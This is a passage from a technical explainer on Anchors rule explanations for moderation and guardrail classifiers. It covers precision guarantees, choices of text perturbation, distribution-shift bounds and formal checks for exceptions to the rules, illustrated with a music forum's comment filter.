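With ε at 0.1, the search may choose a pair of words with 88% precision over one with 96%. The 88% pair would then fail the precision check, and the search would add a third word it didn't need. This would make the rule longer and reduce its coverage, but wouldn't lead to a false claim about its precision. Ranking errors that build up over several rounds have the same effect. Each round has its own δ, so the chance of at least one bad ranking over four rounds could be as high as 20%.

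Errors in the check against τ are more serious because they make the certificate false. The published algorithm applies the same δ to every rule it checks. A beam of 10 can check dozens of rules, and each check is another chance to accept a bad rule. Seldon's code corrects for this by dividing δ by 1 + (B − 1)n, where B is the beam width and n is the number of words. With a beam of 10 and nine words, the divisor is 82, slightly more than the 79 rules that could reach the check. With a beam of 1, the divisor is 1, so there is no correction even if the search checks a new rule in every round.

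The code also doesn't correct for checking the same rule repeatedly. In the example above, the program checked the bound after 267 variants, found it too low, and checked again after 367. Extending the sample a few times like this can double the chance of a false certificate, as the previous section showed.

Another problem is that the check reuses the counts from the search. A rule that got lucky with its variants is more likely to win its round, and the check then includes those lucky results. This hardly matters for "killed" and "sick", which is 23 points ahead of the other pairs. If 36 pairs had similar precision, the winner's estimate would probably be too high.

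An analyst could solve all of these problems by using a β that covers all 511 rules and every possible stopping point. But the analyst would then need about 1,900 tests to show that a rule the filter follows on 98% of variants has a precision of at least 95%, compared with 247 for one rule checked once. Checking only the finished rule on a few hundred new variants, as described in the previous section, requires far fewer tests.

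Seldon's code also departs from the published condition by accepting a rule if the estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. With a threshold of 95%, the lower bound therefore only has to be above 90%. Suppose a rule has a true precision of 94%, and the program tests it in batches of 100 with δ at 10%. The program accepts the rule if at most four variants in the first batch fail, and draws a second batch if exactly five do. This rule passes about 35% of the time. A rule with a true precision just under 90% passes less than 3% of the time, so "at least 90%" would be a fair description of the result.

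If no rule passes, the library returns the most precise one it found, with a warning. When the search runs automatically on thousands of comments, users can check for that warning to tell which rules failed.

Sampling can also take too long. If two words both have a precision of about 50%, KL-LUCB needs roughly 4,000 variants of each to get within a tolerance of 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising ε or δ, or limiting the number of samples. If a limit stops the ranking early, the ranking guarantee no longer applies, and the winner is the candidate with the best estimate so far. If it stops the final check early, the rule has not been shown to be an anchor, but the analyst can still report the bound that the data support. With a limit of 267 variants, for instance, the forum's rule would have a precision of at least 94.8%, before any correction for the search.

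### Rules that are too long or empty

Anchors gives its least useful answers for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose the poster rewrites the comment as "You slaughtered it last night, what a solo", and the filter scores it at 0.81, barely over the threshold of 0.8. Replacing almost any word could bring the score below the threshold. A rule that requires only "slaughtered" might hold for half of the variants, and requiring each extra word would raise that share only a little, so the search might not reach 95% until it had fixed seven of the eight words. That rule would cover less than 1% of the variants, so the poster would learn almost nothing from it.

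Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave one man a probability of 57%, and the anchor for this prediction had conditions on nine of the 12 facts in his record, including his age, race, occupation and education. A long rule does at least show that the decision was close, but an operator who can see the score already knows that. Ribeiro and colleagues say very rare classes can also need long rules, which could affect filters for uncommon kinds of harm.

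For comments that the filter allows, the algorithm often returns an empty rule. Most comments are harmless, and changing a few words seldom makes them look harmful. If the filter allows more than 95% of a comment's variants, the empty rule counts as an anchor, with a coverage of 100%. According to Seldon's documentation, this can be typical of very imbalanced data. Anchors are therefore much better at explaining why a filter blocked a comment than why it allowed one.

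Two anchors can also contradict each other. The forum might have one rule that the filter blocks comments with "killed" and "sick", and another, found from a different comment, that it allows comments with "beautiful" and "solo". A comment with all four words meets the conditions of both rules, so the filter's decision must violate one. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare, and suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

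### A search with a proof about rule length

Anchors does not guarantee short rules. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) shows how long they can get. Consider a filter that blocks a text if it contains exactly one of two particular words. A rule that fixes both words, each as present or absent, determines the decision completely. But if each word is present half the time, fixing either one alone leaves the filter blocking 50% of variants, the same as fixing any irrelevant word. A search guided only by precision therefore has no basis for choosing which word to add first, and may add every irrelevant word before it finds the two that matter. Blanc and colleagues say that the beam search fails on similar examples.

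Their algorithm instead looks for the feature that, when fixed, makes the classifier's decision most stable. It measures noise sensitivity, the chance that the decision changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability p. At a p of 10%, the decision of the two-word filter changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either of the two relevant words reduces this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant word leaves it at 9.5%. The algorithm therefore finds a relevant word straight away, fixes it, and repeats the calculation for the remaining words.

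The algorithm's choices across all possible inputs form a decision tree. The full tree could be far too large to build, but explaining one input requires only one path through it. Blanc and colleagues prove that for most inputs, the resulting rule is precise and that its length depends on how complex the classifier's decisions are on average, not on the total number of features. This average-case guarantee matters because earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can come close to the shortest rule for every input unless P = NP.

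The theorem assumes that every feature has two values and that all combinations are equally likely. If the features are the words of a vocabulary, a typical input then contains about half of those words, far more than a forum comment does. The assumption is more realistic for variants of one comment in which a program keeps or replaces each word with equal probability. But δ is then the share of those variants on which the method may fail, and the original comment could be one of them.

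Blanc and colleagues' algorithm has a safeguard that Anchors lacks. After choosing a rule, it checks the rule's precision with new queries to the classifier and returns nothing if the rule fails. Some inputs may therefore get no explanation, but a returned rule has passed a test on queries that the search did not use. Other rule searches could add the same final check.

### Reusing a rule for another comment

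Anchors is slow when the classifier is a language model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when Llama 3, an older model with 8 billion parameters, judged whether short movie reviews were positive. They reduced this to 59 seconds by reusing work from earlier explanations.

Their method stores an unfinished rule, with a precision of about 80%, for each input it explains. When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, the method replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new input, then adds words until the rule reaches 95% precision. For example, if the forum had stored the rule "killed" and "sick" and then blocked "You slaughtered it on Friday, that riff was sick", the search would start from "slaughtered" and "sick" instead of an empty rule.

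The old rule's guarantee doesn't carry over, because its precision was an average over variants of a different comment. The filter might treat "slaughtered" differently from "killed". MAnchors therefore estimates the precision again on variants of the new input. In principle, this gives the new rule its own guarantee, and the old rule only affects where the search begins.

Two details in the paper weaken this guarantee. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and call this the Anchors default, although the published value is 0.05. By their own definition, a δ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that the precision is at least 95%. The last line of their pseudocode returns the candidate with the most coverage, which may not be the one whose precision the program just checked. This may be an error in the write-up, because MAnchors had nearly the same precision as ordinary Anchors in their experiments.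 But anyone who wants to certify a rule from MAnchors should set δ explicitly and test the returned rule again.

The reused rules were also somewhat longer, averaging 5.4 words instead of 4.3, and their coverage fell from 10% to 9%. For models that take less compute to run, the method was only about twice as fast as ordinary Anchors. The speedup is therefore largest for language models, which many newer guardrails are built on.

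### Marking the deciding words without a bound

A classifier can also produce an explanation directly, without a search. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small model both to label a prompt as safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the label. Given a request for help with hacking into an account and stealing personal data, it marks "hack", "steal" and "personal data". Marking the words adds little time to the classification.

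To get training data, they asked the language model GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt: why it was safe and why it was unsafe. They used the model's word labels only if it rejected the false premise and agreed with the true one. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the largest version of their guardrail matched these labels with an F1 score (a combination of ordinary precision and recall) of 80%. This score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini about which words matter, but the guardrail could reach its decisions for other reasons.

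Islam and Surdeanu tested this by masking the marked words and running the guardrail again. On AEGIS2.0, the guardrail's F1 score for finding unsafe prompts fell from 88% to 66% with one word masked, and to 38% with three. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, masking three words reduced the score only from 88% to 78%. The marked words clearly influence the decision, but on WildGuardMix the guardrail could usually make the same decision without the top three.

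Masking also measures something different from Anchors. It tests whether the decision changes when the marked words are removed, while rule precision measures how often the decision stays the same when the marked words remain and the rest of the text changes. The two methods can give different results for the same word. If a comment contains two slurs and either is enough for a block, masking one doesn't change the decision, but a rule requiring that slur would have a precision near 100%.

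The guardrail's list of words comes with no precision, coverage or failure probability, so a moderator can't tell how often the same words would lead to the same decision in another comment. But the list is an easy source of candidate rules, which an analyst could test on fresh variants.

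## Choosing the text variants from which precision is estimated

A rule's precision is an average over D, the process that generates the variants. If the analyst changes D, the same rule for the same filter gets a different precision, and neither figure is wrong.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* uses a simple classifier that labels film reviews by adding up word weights. The classifier labels one sentence negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Seldon ran Anchors on this sentence with five ways of replacing words and got five different rules.

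| Replacement for words outside the rule | Rule found | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| A blank token, "UNK" | "flashy" | 99% |
| Any of the 100 most similar words | "exercise", "vapid" | 99% |
| The 20 most similar words, favouring the closest | "exercise", "flashy" | 100% |
| A language model's suggestions, each drawn separately | "exercise", "flashy", "opaque" | 95% |
| A language model's suggestions, drawn one after another | "flashy", "exercise", "vapid" | 96% |

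Seldon shows only one run per setting, so luck in the search may explain some of the differences. The sample variants also suggest a systematic cause, which is that a language model adds new words instead of only removing them as blanks do. When the model replaced "emotionally vapid" with "deeply imaginative", the classifier's label changed to positive. "Flashy" alone may be enough for a negative label only if nothing else in the sentence sounds like praise.

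### What blanking does to a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper describes replacing words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau point out in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the published code instead gives each word outside the rule an independent one-half chance of being replaced with "UNK". When they examined the code in February 2023, it had no similar-word option, although users could choose to have the language model BERT generate replacements. Seldon's version has the same default.

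The music forum's rule fixes two of the nine words in the blocked comment, so blanking can produce only 2^7, or 128, variants, all equally likely. The analyst could run all of them through the filter and calculate the precision exactly, with no failure probability. But the result would describe how the filter treats texts like "UNK killed it UNK UNK, that UNK was sick", which members would not post.

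Lopardo and colleagues worked out which rules blanking leads to for simple classifiers. Their analysis assumes a search that checks every possible rule, and a classifier that works from word counts and ignores "UNK". They start with a classifier that gives a positive label if a text contains every word on a list. If a listed word occurs m times in the text, all its copies disappear with probability 2^(−m), so

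prec(A) = Π (1 − 2^(−m)), multiplying over the listed words that the rule A does not fix

The classifier from the first section labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If a review says "very" four times and "good" once, the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%, which is below the threshold, so Anchors has to add "very". A fifth "very" raises the precision of "good" to 96.9%, which is above the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues ran the default code 100 times on such a review, and the rule usually omitted "very".

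The 96.9% is correct for the blanked variants but badly wrong for real reviews. In real reviews, the precision of "good" is the share of reviews with "good" that also contain "very". If that share is one in ten, the precision is 10%. A program that blanked all copies of a word together would avoid this particular error.

For linear classifiers, which add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, blanking turns the total into a sum of coin tosses. Let w_j be the weight of one copy of word j, m_j the number of copies in the text, a_j the number that the rule fixes, and λ₀ a constant. The classifier gives the original label if the total is above zero. For long texts, the precision is then roughly

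prec(A) ≈ Φ(μ/σ), with μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ w_j (m_j + a_j) and σ² = ¼ Σ w_j² (m_j − a_j)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing a word with a positive weight raises the average total μ and reduces its spread σ. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under a condition on λ₀, the search picks words in decreasing order of weight until the approximate precision reaches the threshold. The weights include a factor that is larger for words that are rare in the training texts.

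This is reassuring about the choice of words, but the precision doesn't necessarily carry over to other comments, because blanking never tests the rule with friendly words that the original comment didn't contain. Suppose a simpler filter blocks a comment if its word weights add up to more than 5. "Killed" has a weight of 4 and "sick" 3, while four of the other words in the blocked comment add 0.5 each and three subtract 0.5 each. Under blanking, the rule "killed" has a precision of 53%, and the rule "killed" and "sick" has a precision of 100%, because the total can't fall below 5.5. But a member might write "Beautiful, thanks, you killed it, sick set", and if "beautiful" and "thanks" each subtract 1.5, the filter could allow that comment.

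In experiments, the rules matched the theory better when the classifier was less confident. Lopardo and colleagues compared the rules for a linear classifier with its highest-weighted words, using the Jaccard index (the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set). The average index was 0.35 for Yelp restaurant reviews overall, but 0.80 for those that the classifier had labelled with less than 75% confidence. When the classifier is very confident, many different rules reach 95% precision, and the code picks among them more or less at random. An operator who explains the same high-scoring comment twice may therefore get two different rules.

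A rule can include a word that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of zero and ran the default code 100 times on one review, and four of the ten most common rules contained "indie". They attribute this to the search, which uses estimated precisions and can prefer a rule whose estimate is high by chance. An exhaustive search with exact precisions would never include such a word, because dropping it gives a shorter rule with the same precision. The precision claimed for a rule containing "indie" can still be true, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the word influenced the label.

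### Inputs that the classifier never saw in training

A classifier based on word counts ignores "UNK" if it never occurred in training. A classifier built on a language model receives it as part of the text, and its response to a sentence full of UNKs may have little to do with how it treats normal sentences. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of training BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then replacing a word with BERT's mask token. The training data contained no masks, so the classifier's answer depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, not on what it learned about sentiment.

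When five ways of removing the same random words were compared, the classifiers lost the least accuracy with the mask token and with hiding words from the model's attention mechanism. Setting a word's internal representation to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more, and averaging over replacements suggested by a language model often lowered it by over 10 points more. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, though, because a replacement word can change the sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label.

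The effect of blanking a word can depend on the model. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that zeroing a word's representation did not fully hide it from classifiers that average over all the words in a text, so these classifiers needed an extra masking step.

Newer guardrails often use instruction-tuned language models, and blanks may be a particular problem for them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested an instruction-tuned model from Google's Gemma family. A detector often flagged inputs with blank tokens, mask tokens or missing words as unlike the model's normal data, but it accepted inputs in which another language model had rewritten the words.

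Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on texts with randomly removed words, so that it becomes familiar with such texts. This reduced accuracy on normal texts by only 0.7 points on average. It also changed how sufficient the rules looked. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the words chosen by Anchors lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 12 points and the retrained model's by 31. On four other datasets, the drop was about the same or smaller for the retrained model, so an analyst can't assume that blanking always makes a rule look more sufficient than it is. An operator who buys access to someone else's filter also can't retrain it, and a rule for the retrained filter may not hold for the old one.

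### Variants that read like real comments

The alternatives to blanking give more natural text, but each has its own bias.

| Source of variants | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tokens | The remaining words and their order | Grammar; adds no new content |
| Similar words | Length and parts of speech | Meaning; every variant has the same sentence structure |
| A masked language model | Most of the grammar and context | Variety; favours common and predictable words |
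| Texts written by a large model | Fluency, with new sentence structures | How often each kind of comment occurs |
| Real messages | Actual wording and frequencies | Little, if the log is complete; rare rules have few examples |

Similar-word replacement relies on word embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar contexts. It can produce very odd sentences, such as a variant in Seldon's film example that began "thievery intentionally flashy but hysterically gray". Restricting the choice to the closest words makes the text more coherent, but it also keeps the variants closer to the original, which makes the test easier for the rule to pass. Similar-word replacement also never turns the forum's comment into a question or a sentence about someone else's illness.

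A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts words that fit the gaps in a sentence. According to Seldon's documentation, its software can fill several gaps all at once, which is fast but can produce clashes like "visually an exercise", or one at a time, so that each new word depends on those already filled in. In a small test on restaurant reviews, Lopardo and colleagues found that replacing words with BERT was ten times slower than blanking them out and produced longer rules.

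BERT also guesses the original word about half the time, according to a finding cited in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022). If the program masks each of the seven free words in the forum's comment with probability one half, and BERT restores half of the masked words, each word changes a quarter of the time. About 13% of the variants (0.75 to the power of 7) would then be identical to the original comment. The filter necessarily blocks these, so they count as successes without testing anything.

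To save time, Seldon's fast method can also mask 10 copies of a sentence in different places and generate 100 variants from them. This affects the bound because variants from the same masked copy share most of their words, so their results are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the 100 variants carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, by the design-effect formula.

Balkır and colleagues used a language model that can fill a gap with one to seven tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows new sentence structures. For a template saying that some group "are the dumbest people", one variant began with "I don't believe that", which reverses the meaning. The variants were mixed in quality and tended to be worse when there were more gaps.

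They trained this model only on harmless texts so that its completions would show whether a word itself triggers a block. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether mentioning a religious group is enough for a filter to block a text. A model trained on all kinds of comments might complete the sentence with abuse, and the filter would then be right to block it. But an operator who wants to predict how many comments the rule will catch needs harmful and harmless completions in the same proportions as in real traffic. The same rule can have a very different precision under these two sampling distributions.

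Balkır and colleagues also tested whether results from generated variants carry over to other sentences. They trained six hate-speech classifiers and measured each word's sufficiency, which is a weighted version of the precision of a one-word rule. In one classifier, the sufficiency was 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". That classifier wrongly flagged 78% of a separate set of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women, so the bias found with the generated variants was real. The scores were less useful for predicting exact error rates. One classifier with a sufficiency of 0.71 for "women" had an error rate of 36%, while another with a sufficiency of 0.74 for "Muslims" had an error rate of 78%.

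A large language model can write entire comments, which makes it the easiest way to get situations that word replacement misses. A strict paraphrase preserves the meaning, so it tests only changes in wording. It may also drop "killed" or "sick", so a program has to check that each variant still satisfies the rule. Asking the model for new comments with both words gives more variety, but the prompt determines how many are jokes, complaints or threats. The model may also refuse to write slurs, or tone them down. If the analyst draws such comments independently, counting failures among them gives a valid bound for that model with that prompt.

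Real messages avoid most of these problems. The analyst can run last year's 1,000 comments with both words through the filter. But the sample must come from all submitted comments, not only the published ones. The forum published only the 10 that the filter allowed, so the rule would appear to have a precision of zero on published comments. Rules that cover few comments are harder to test this way. If a rule covers one comment in 10,000, the forum gets only 20 examples a year, fewer than the 59 it would need for a 95% certificate even if the filter blocked them all.

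### Negation, quotation and reclaimed slurs

Blanking out words can remove a "not" from a comment, but it can't add one, attribute the comment's words to someone else, or turn an insult into something the writer says with pride. Such changes often determine whether a text is harmful, so a good filter should respond to them.

Suppose moderators sort last year's 1,000 comments containing "killed" and "sick" into four groups. All the comments are praise, but some have features that the variants of the blocked comment lack.

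| Group | Example | Comments | Blocked | Rule precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise | "You killed it, sick set" | 900 | 897 | 99.7% |
| Negation | "You never killed it like this before, sick set" | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Quotation | "My dad's review: 'They killed it. Sick band.'" | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Reclaimed slur | "This queer kid says you killed it, sick set" | 30 | 30 | 100% |

All the blanked variants resemble the first group, so they give no information about the other three. The rule is much less reliable for quotations, but quotations are so rare that the overall precision is still 99%. If a fifth of the comments contained quotations and the rates within each group stayed the same, the precision would be 94.6%, too low for the rule to count as an anchor.

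The last group has perfect precision because the filter wrongly blocks every friendly comment in it. "Queer" is an old insult that many people now use to describe themselves, and perhaps the extra word pushes the score even higher.

Blanking would also miss this problem if the slur were part of the rule. Suppose the filter blocks "Keep that queer act off our stage" and Anchors returns the rule that comments containing "queer" and "stage" are blocked. The variants are all copies of that hostile sentence with words blanked out, so they don't test how the filter treats "Proud to be the first queer drummer on this stage". If the filter allows that comment, the rule is less precise than the analyst thinks; if it blocks the comment, the rule holds, but the filter is treating people unfairly for describing themselves.

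### How far precision can fall in use

When sampled inputs differ from those in use, two bounds limit how much higher the rule's failure rate can be in use than in the sample. Let P be the distribution of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule, and Q the distribution of inputs in use that satisfy it. Let F be the set of inputs on which the filter's decision differs from its decision on the original comment. The rule's failure rate is then P(F) for sampled inputs and Q(F) for inputs in use.

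The first bound uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs S:

d = max |Q(S) − P(S)|

Since F is one such set, the two failure rates can differ by at most d:

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d

If the precision is 97% on sampled inputs and d is 0.1, the precision in use is at least 87%. It would be close to 87% if one real comment in ten were of a kind that the sampling never produces and the filter allowed all of those comments.

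The second bound compares the probabilities of individual inputs. Suppose no input z is more than M times as likely in use as in sampling, so that Q(z) ≤ M · P(z). Adding up over all the inputs in F gives

Q(F) = Σ Q(z) ≤ M · Σ P(z) = M · P(F)

With a failure rate of 3% and an M of 5, the second bound on the failure rate in use is 15%, so the precision is at least 85%. The first bound is slightly tighter in this case, but the second is much tighter when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 0.5%, the second bound is 2.5% and the first is 10.5%.

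The bounds also show how much extra testing a mismatch requires. To certify a precision of 95% in use when M is 5, the analyst has to show 99% on the sampled inputs, which takes 299 clean variants instead of 59. When d is 0.1, no amount of testing can certify 95%, because even a perfect rule would get a guarantee of only 90%. If the analyst has to estimate d or M, the chance that the estimate is too low adds to the failure probability δ.

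Nobody knows d or M for text. Almost every real comment is unique, so two samples of comments will have hardly any texts in common, and comparing them text by text would suggest that d is close to 1 even if they come from the same distribution. M is even harder to find because it depends on the most underrepresented text, which may not be in any sample. Although a language model can calculate its probability of generating a given comment, nobody can calculate the probability that a member will post it.

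We know the bounds are useless for blanked variants. Of the 128 variants of the forum's comment, 127 contain a blank and so never occur in real traffic, which makes d at least 0.99. M is infinite because blanking can't produce any real comment except the original. Similar-word replacement also gives an infinite M, since every variant has nine words in the same grammatical pattern. The rule may still work well in use, as it did last year, but we can't guarantee that from the blanked variants.

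An analyst can estimate a lower bound on d by training a second classifier to tell sampled variants from real comments. If it is right with probability a on new examples, half of them from each source, then d is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 80% means that d is at least 0.6. A certificate needs an upper bound on d, which this method doesn't provide, because a better classifier might find a difference even if this one does no better than chance.

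Comparing specific features also gives lower limits. In the forum's example, 10% of real comments are in groups that blanking never produces, so d is at least 0.1 on that evidence alone. If 5% of real comments contain a negation but only 1% of the variants do, M is at least 5. These comparisons are most useful for deciding what to sample next. The analyst might ask a large model for several hundred comments with quotations, estimate the precision for that group, and then weight each group by its share of real traffic:

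precision in use = Σ (share of group in use) × (precision within group)

This replaces one broad assumption with several narrower ones. The generated quotations must still resemble real ones, and the moderators must have thought of every group that matters. With only the 20 real quotations, of which the filter blocked 15, the exact 95% lower bound on precision for that group is 54%.

An analyst who draws the test inputs at random from the real comments that satisfy the rule needs neither d nor M. The count of failures then applies directly to the forum's traffic, as long as that traffic stays the same.

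## Testing a rule on inputs it was not built from

A precision estimate describes the inputs the analyst sampled while searching for the rule. To test whether the rule holds elsewhere, the analyst has to apply it to inputs not used in the search and count how often the classifier's decision differs from the rule's prediction.

### The 2018 test on held-out records

Ribeiro and colleagues ran this kind of test on three datasets about incomes, released prisoners and loans. They divided each dataset into three parts, trained models on the first, found an anchor for every record in the second, and applied the anchors to the third. A simulated user predicted the model's output whenever a record met an anchor's conditions, and otherwise made no prediction. The table gives the average share of correct predictions, with the average coverage in brackets.

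| Model's task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high income | 95.6% (10.7%) | 96.2% (9.7%) | 95.6% (7.6%) |
| Predict re-arrest | 95.8% (6.8%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 93.4% (1.1%) |
| Predict a bad loan | 99.7% (28.6%) | 99.3% (28.4%) | 96.7% (16.6%) |

The target was 95%, and two of the nine averages fell short, both for re-arrest. Each average covers many anchors, so even an average of 95.6% could include individual anchors that did much worse.

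Tables were also a favourable case, because the program makes variants by fixing the anchor's conditions and filling in the rest of the row from real records, so the variants look much like the test records. Blanked comments look nothing like real ones, so these results are weak evidence about rules found by blanking.

Stating clearly when an explanation applies seems to help. LIME, an earlier method from the same team, gives each feature a weight and leaves users to judge which other cases the weights apply to. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every test record was right only 66% to 81% of the time.

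### What people predicted after seeing a rule

Real users may misread a rule or apply it too widely, so Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then guessed its output on ten new records, though they could answer "I don't know". They repeated the task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Precision here is the share of a student's guesses that were right, and coverage is the share of records on which the student guessed.

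| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Re-arrest: precision | Re-arrest: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

With one anchor, the students guessed less often but were nearly always right. With a second anchor, they guessed more often, and their precision on the income task fell to 87.4%, slightly below the figure for LIME. Perhaps some students applied the rules to records that neither covered, or the second rule was less reliable. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a wrong guess lowers precision equally whether the rule failed or the student misapplied it.

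The samples were also small. If the students split evenly between the two methods, 13 of them saw an anchor for the income model, and the perfect score comes from about 56 guesses. Even if those guesses were independent, 56 without an error would show only that the precision is at least 94.8%, at 95% confidence, and guesses by the same student are unlikely to be independent.

The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two images. Their precision with one anchor was 93.0% for the first image and 98.9% for the second, compared with 61.5% and 68.4% before they saw any explanation. A guess about income took them 13 seconds on average with one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation.

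None of these experiments involved a safety classifier. The rules for film reviews, such as "not" and "bad", appear in the paper only as illustrations and were not tested on unseen reviews.

### Searching every possible input for an exception

A held-out test can miss rare exceptions. For some models, a program can search all possible inputs instead. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree adds an amount to the score of one class, and the class with the highest total wins. Ignatiev and colleagues turned every path through every tree into a logical constraint, for example that if an animal gives milk, the score for "mammal" increases by 0.3615. They then used a solver to either find an input that satisfies the anchor but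 gets a different label, or prove that none exists.

In one example, a model sorts animals into seven classes. It labels a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors returns the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. A rule with no exceptions needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

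Ignatiev and colleagues checked an anchor for every distinct record in five datasets. When an anchor had an exception, their program looked for a set of conditions with no exceptions, keeping as many of the original conditions as it could.

| Dataset | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions per anchor | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
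| Re-arrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Rules without exceptions are therefore possible, but they can be long. The corrected rules for German credit specify the values of nine of a person's 21 attributes on average, so each applies to far fewer people than the original anchor.

### Whether one exception matters

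A threshold of 95% allows exceptions on up to one in 20 sampled inputs. The forum's filter followed the rule on 99% of last year's 1,000 matching comments, but a solver would count the rule as incorrect because of the ten exceptions.

The formal definition in the Anchors paper allows a rule to have exceptions, but the paper also says more loosely that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) quotes this statement and argues that a rule with an exception fails this description. The next sentence in the Anchors paper does add that the prediction is "(almost) always the same". The criticism is still fair as a warning about how people will read a rule. A moderator who reads "comments with 'killed' and 'sick' are blocked" is unlikely to realize that this means at least 95% of the time, for blanked copies of one comment.

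Some of the exceptions are also inputs that could never occur. A solver that treats every combination of attributes as possible may return a married man listed as a wife. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excludes such inputs by learning regularities from the training data, such as that a married man is a husband, and limiting the solver to inputs that satisfy them. The experiments used 62 versions of 24 datasets and three kinds of model, including binarized neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1.

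| Model | Anchors without an exception, all inputs allowed | Anchors without an exception, impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 14% | 73% |
| Binarized neural network | 7% | 70% |

Most of the apparent failures disappeared, although more than a quarter of the anchors still had an exception. The learned regularities held for about 99% of unseen records, so the method may occasionally exclude a possible input. Marques-Silva accepts that the earlier results treated all inputs as possible, but still concludes that explanations of this kind should not be used where trust matters.

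Anchors for text have exceptions at least as often. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) tested them on small neural networks that classified film reviews and tweets by sentiment. The anchors had average precisions of 97.1% to 99.6%. The paper then let each word outside the anchor vary within a box around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours in the space of word embeddings. Only 0% to 12.5% of the anchors held everywhere in the box, depending on the network and dataset. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so some of the exceptions may not be possible texts. The paper notes that Anchors is not designed to give this kind of guarantee.

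### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated how common exceptions to a rule are, because a rule with one exception in a million inputs is very different from a rule with one in three. They wrote a binarized neural network as a logical formula and used a program to approximately count the formula's solutions. From the counts, they estimated each rule's precision over all possible inputs that satisfy it.

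Researchers trained one network on each of the income, loan and re-arrest datasets and generated anchors for 300 records per dataset. The anchors' reported precision averaged over 99%. Precision measured by counting inputs was lower than reported by an average of 34 percentage points for income, 25 for re-arrest and 13 for loans. When they counted only inputs that shared with the original record at least half of the attributes not fixed by the anchor, the gaps were 20, 21 and 8 points, respectively.

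Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the reported precisions are often unrealistically high. But the two figures measure precision over different distributions of inputs. Anchors draws its variants from real records, so common combinations of attributes count for more, while the model counter weights every combination equally, including those that nobody has. A gap of 34 points shows how far a rule's precision can fall when the sampling distribution changes, not that Anchors miscounted its own samples.

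Equal weights would make little sense for text, because nearly all strings of words are gibberish that no member would post. Even for Narodytska and colleagues' networks, which had about 25 neurons per layer, the formulas needed 21,000 to 75,000 variables. A guardrail with billions of parameters is far too large for this approach, and an operator who rents a filter has no access to its parameters anyway.

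An anchor gives no protection against someone who picks inputs on purpose, and this criticism still matters to an operator. Suppose the forum relied on a rule that its filter blocks any comment with two particular threatening words. A poster who wants to get such a threat through needs only one exception, and the solver results suggest that one usually exists. For ordinary comments, exceptions matter in proportion to how often members write them. Neither the solver nor the model counter measured that frequency, but a count on real messages does.

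### Measuring a whole set of rules

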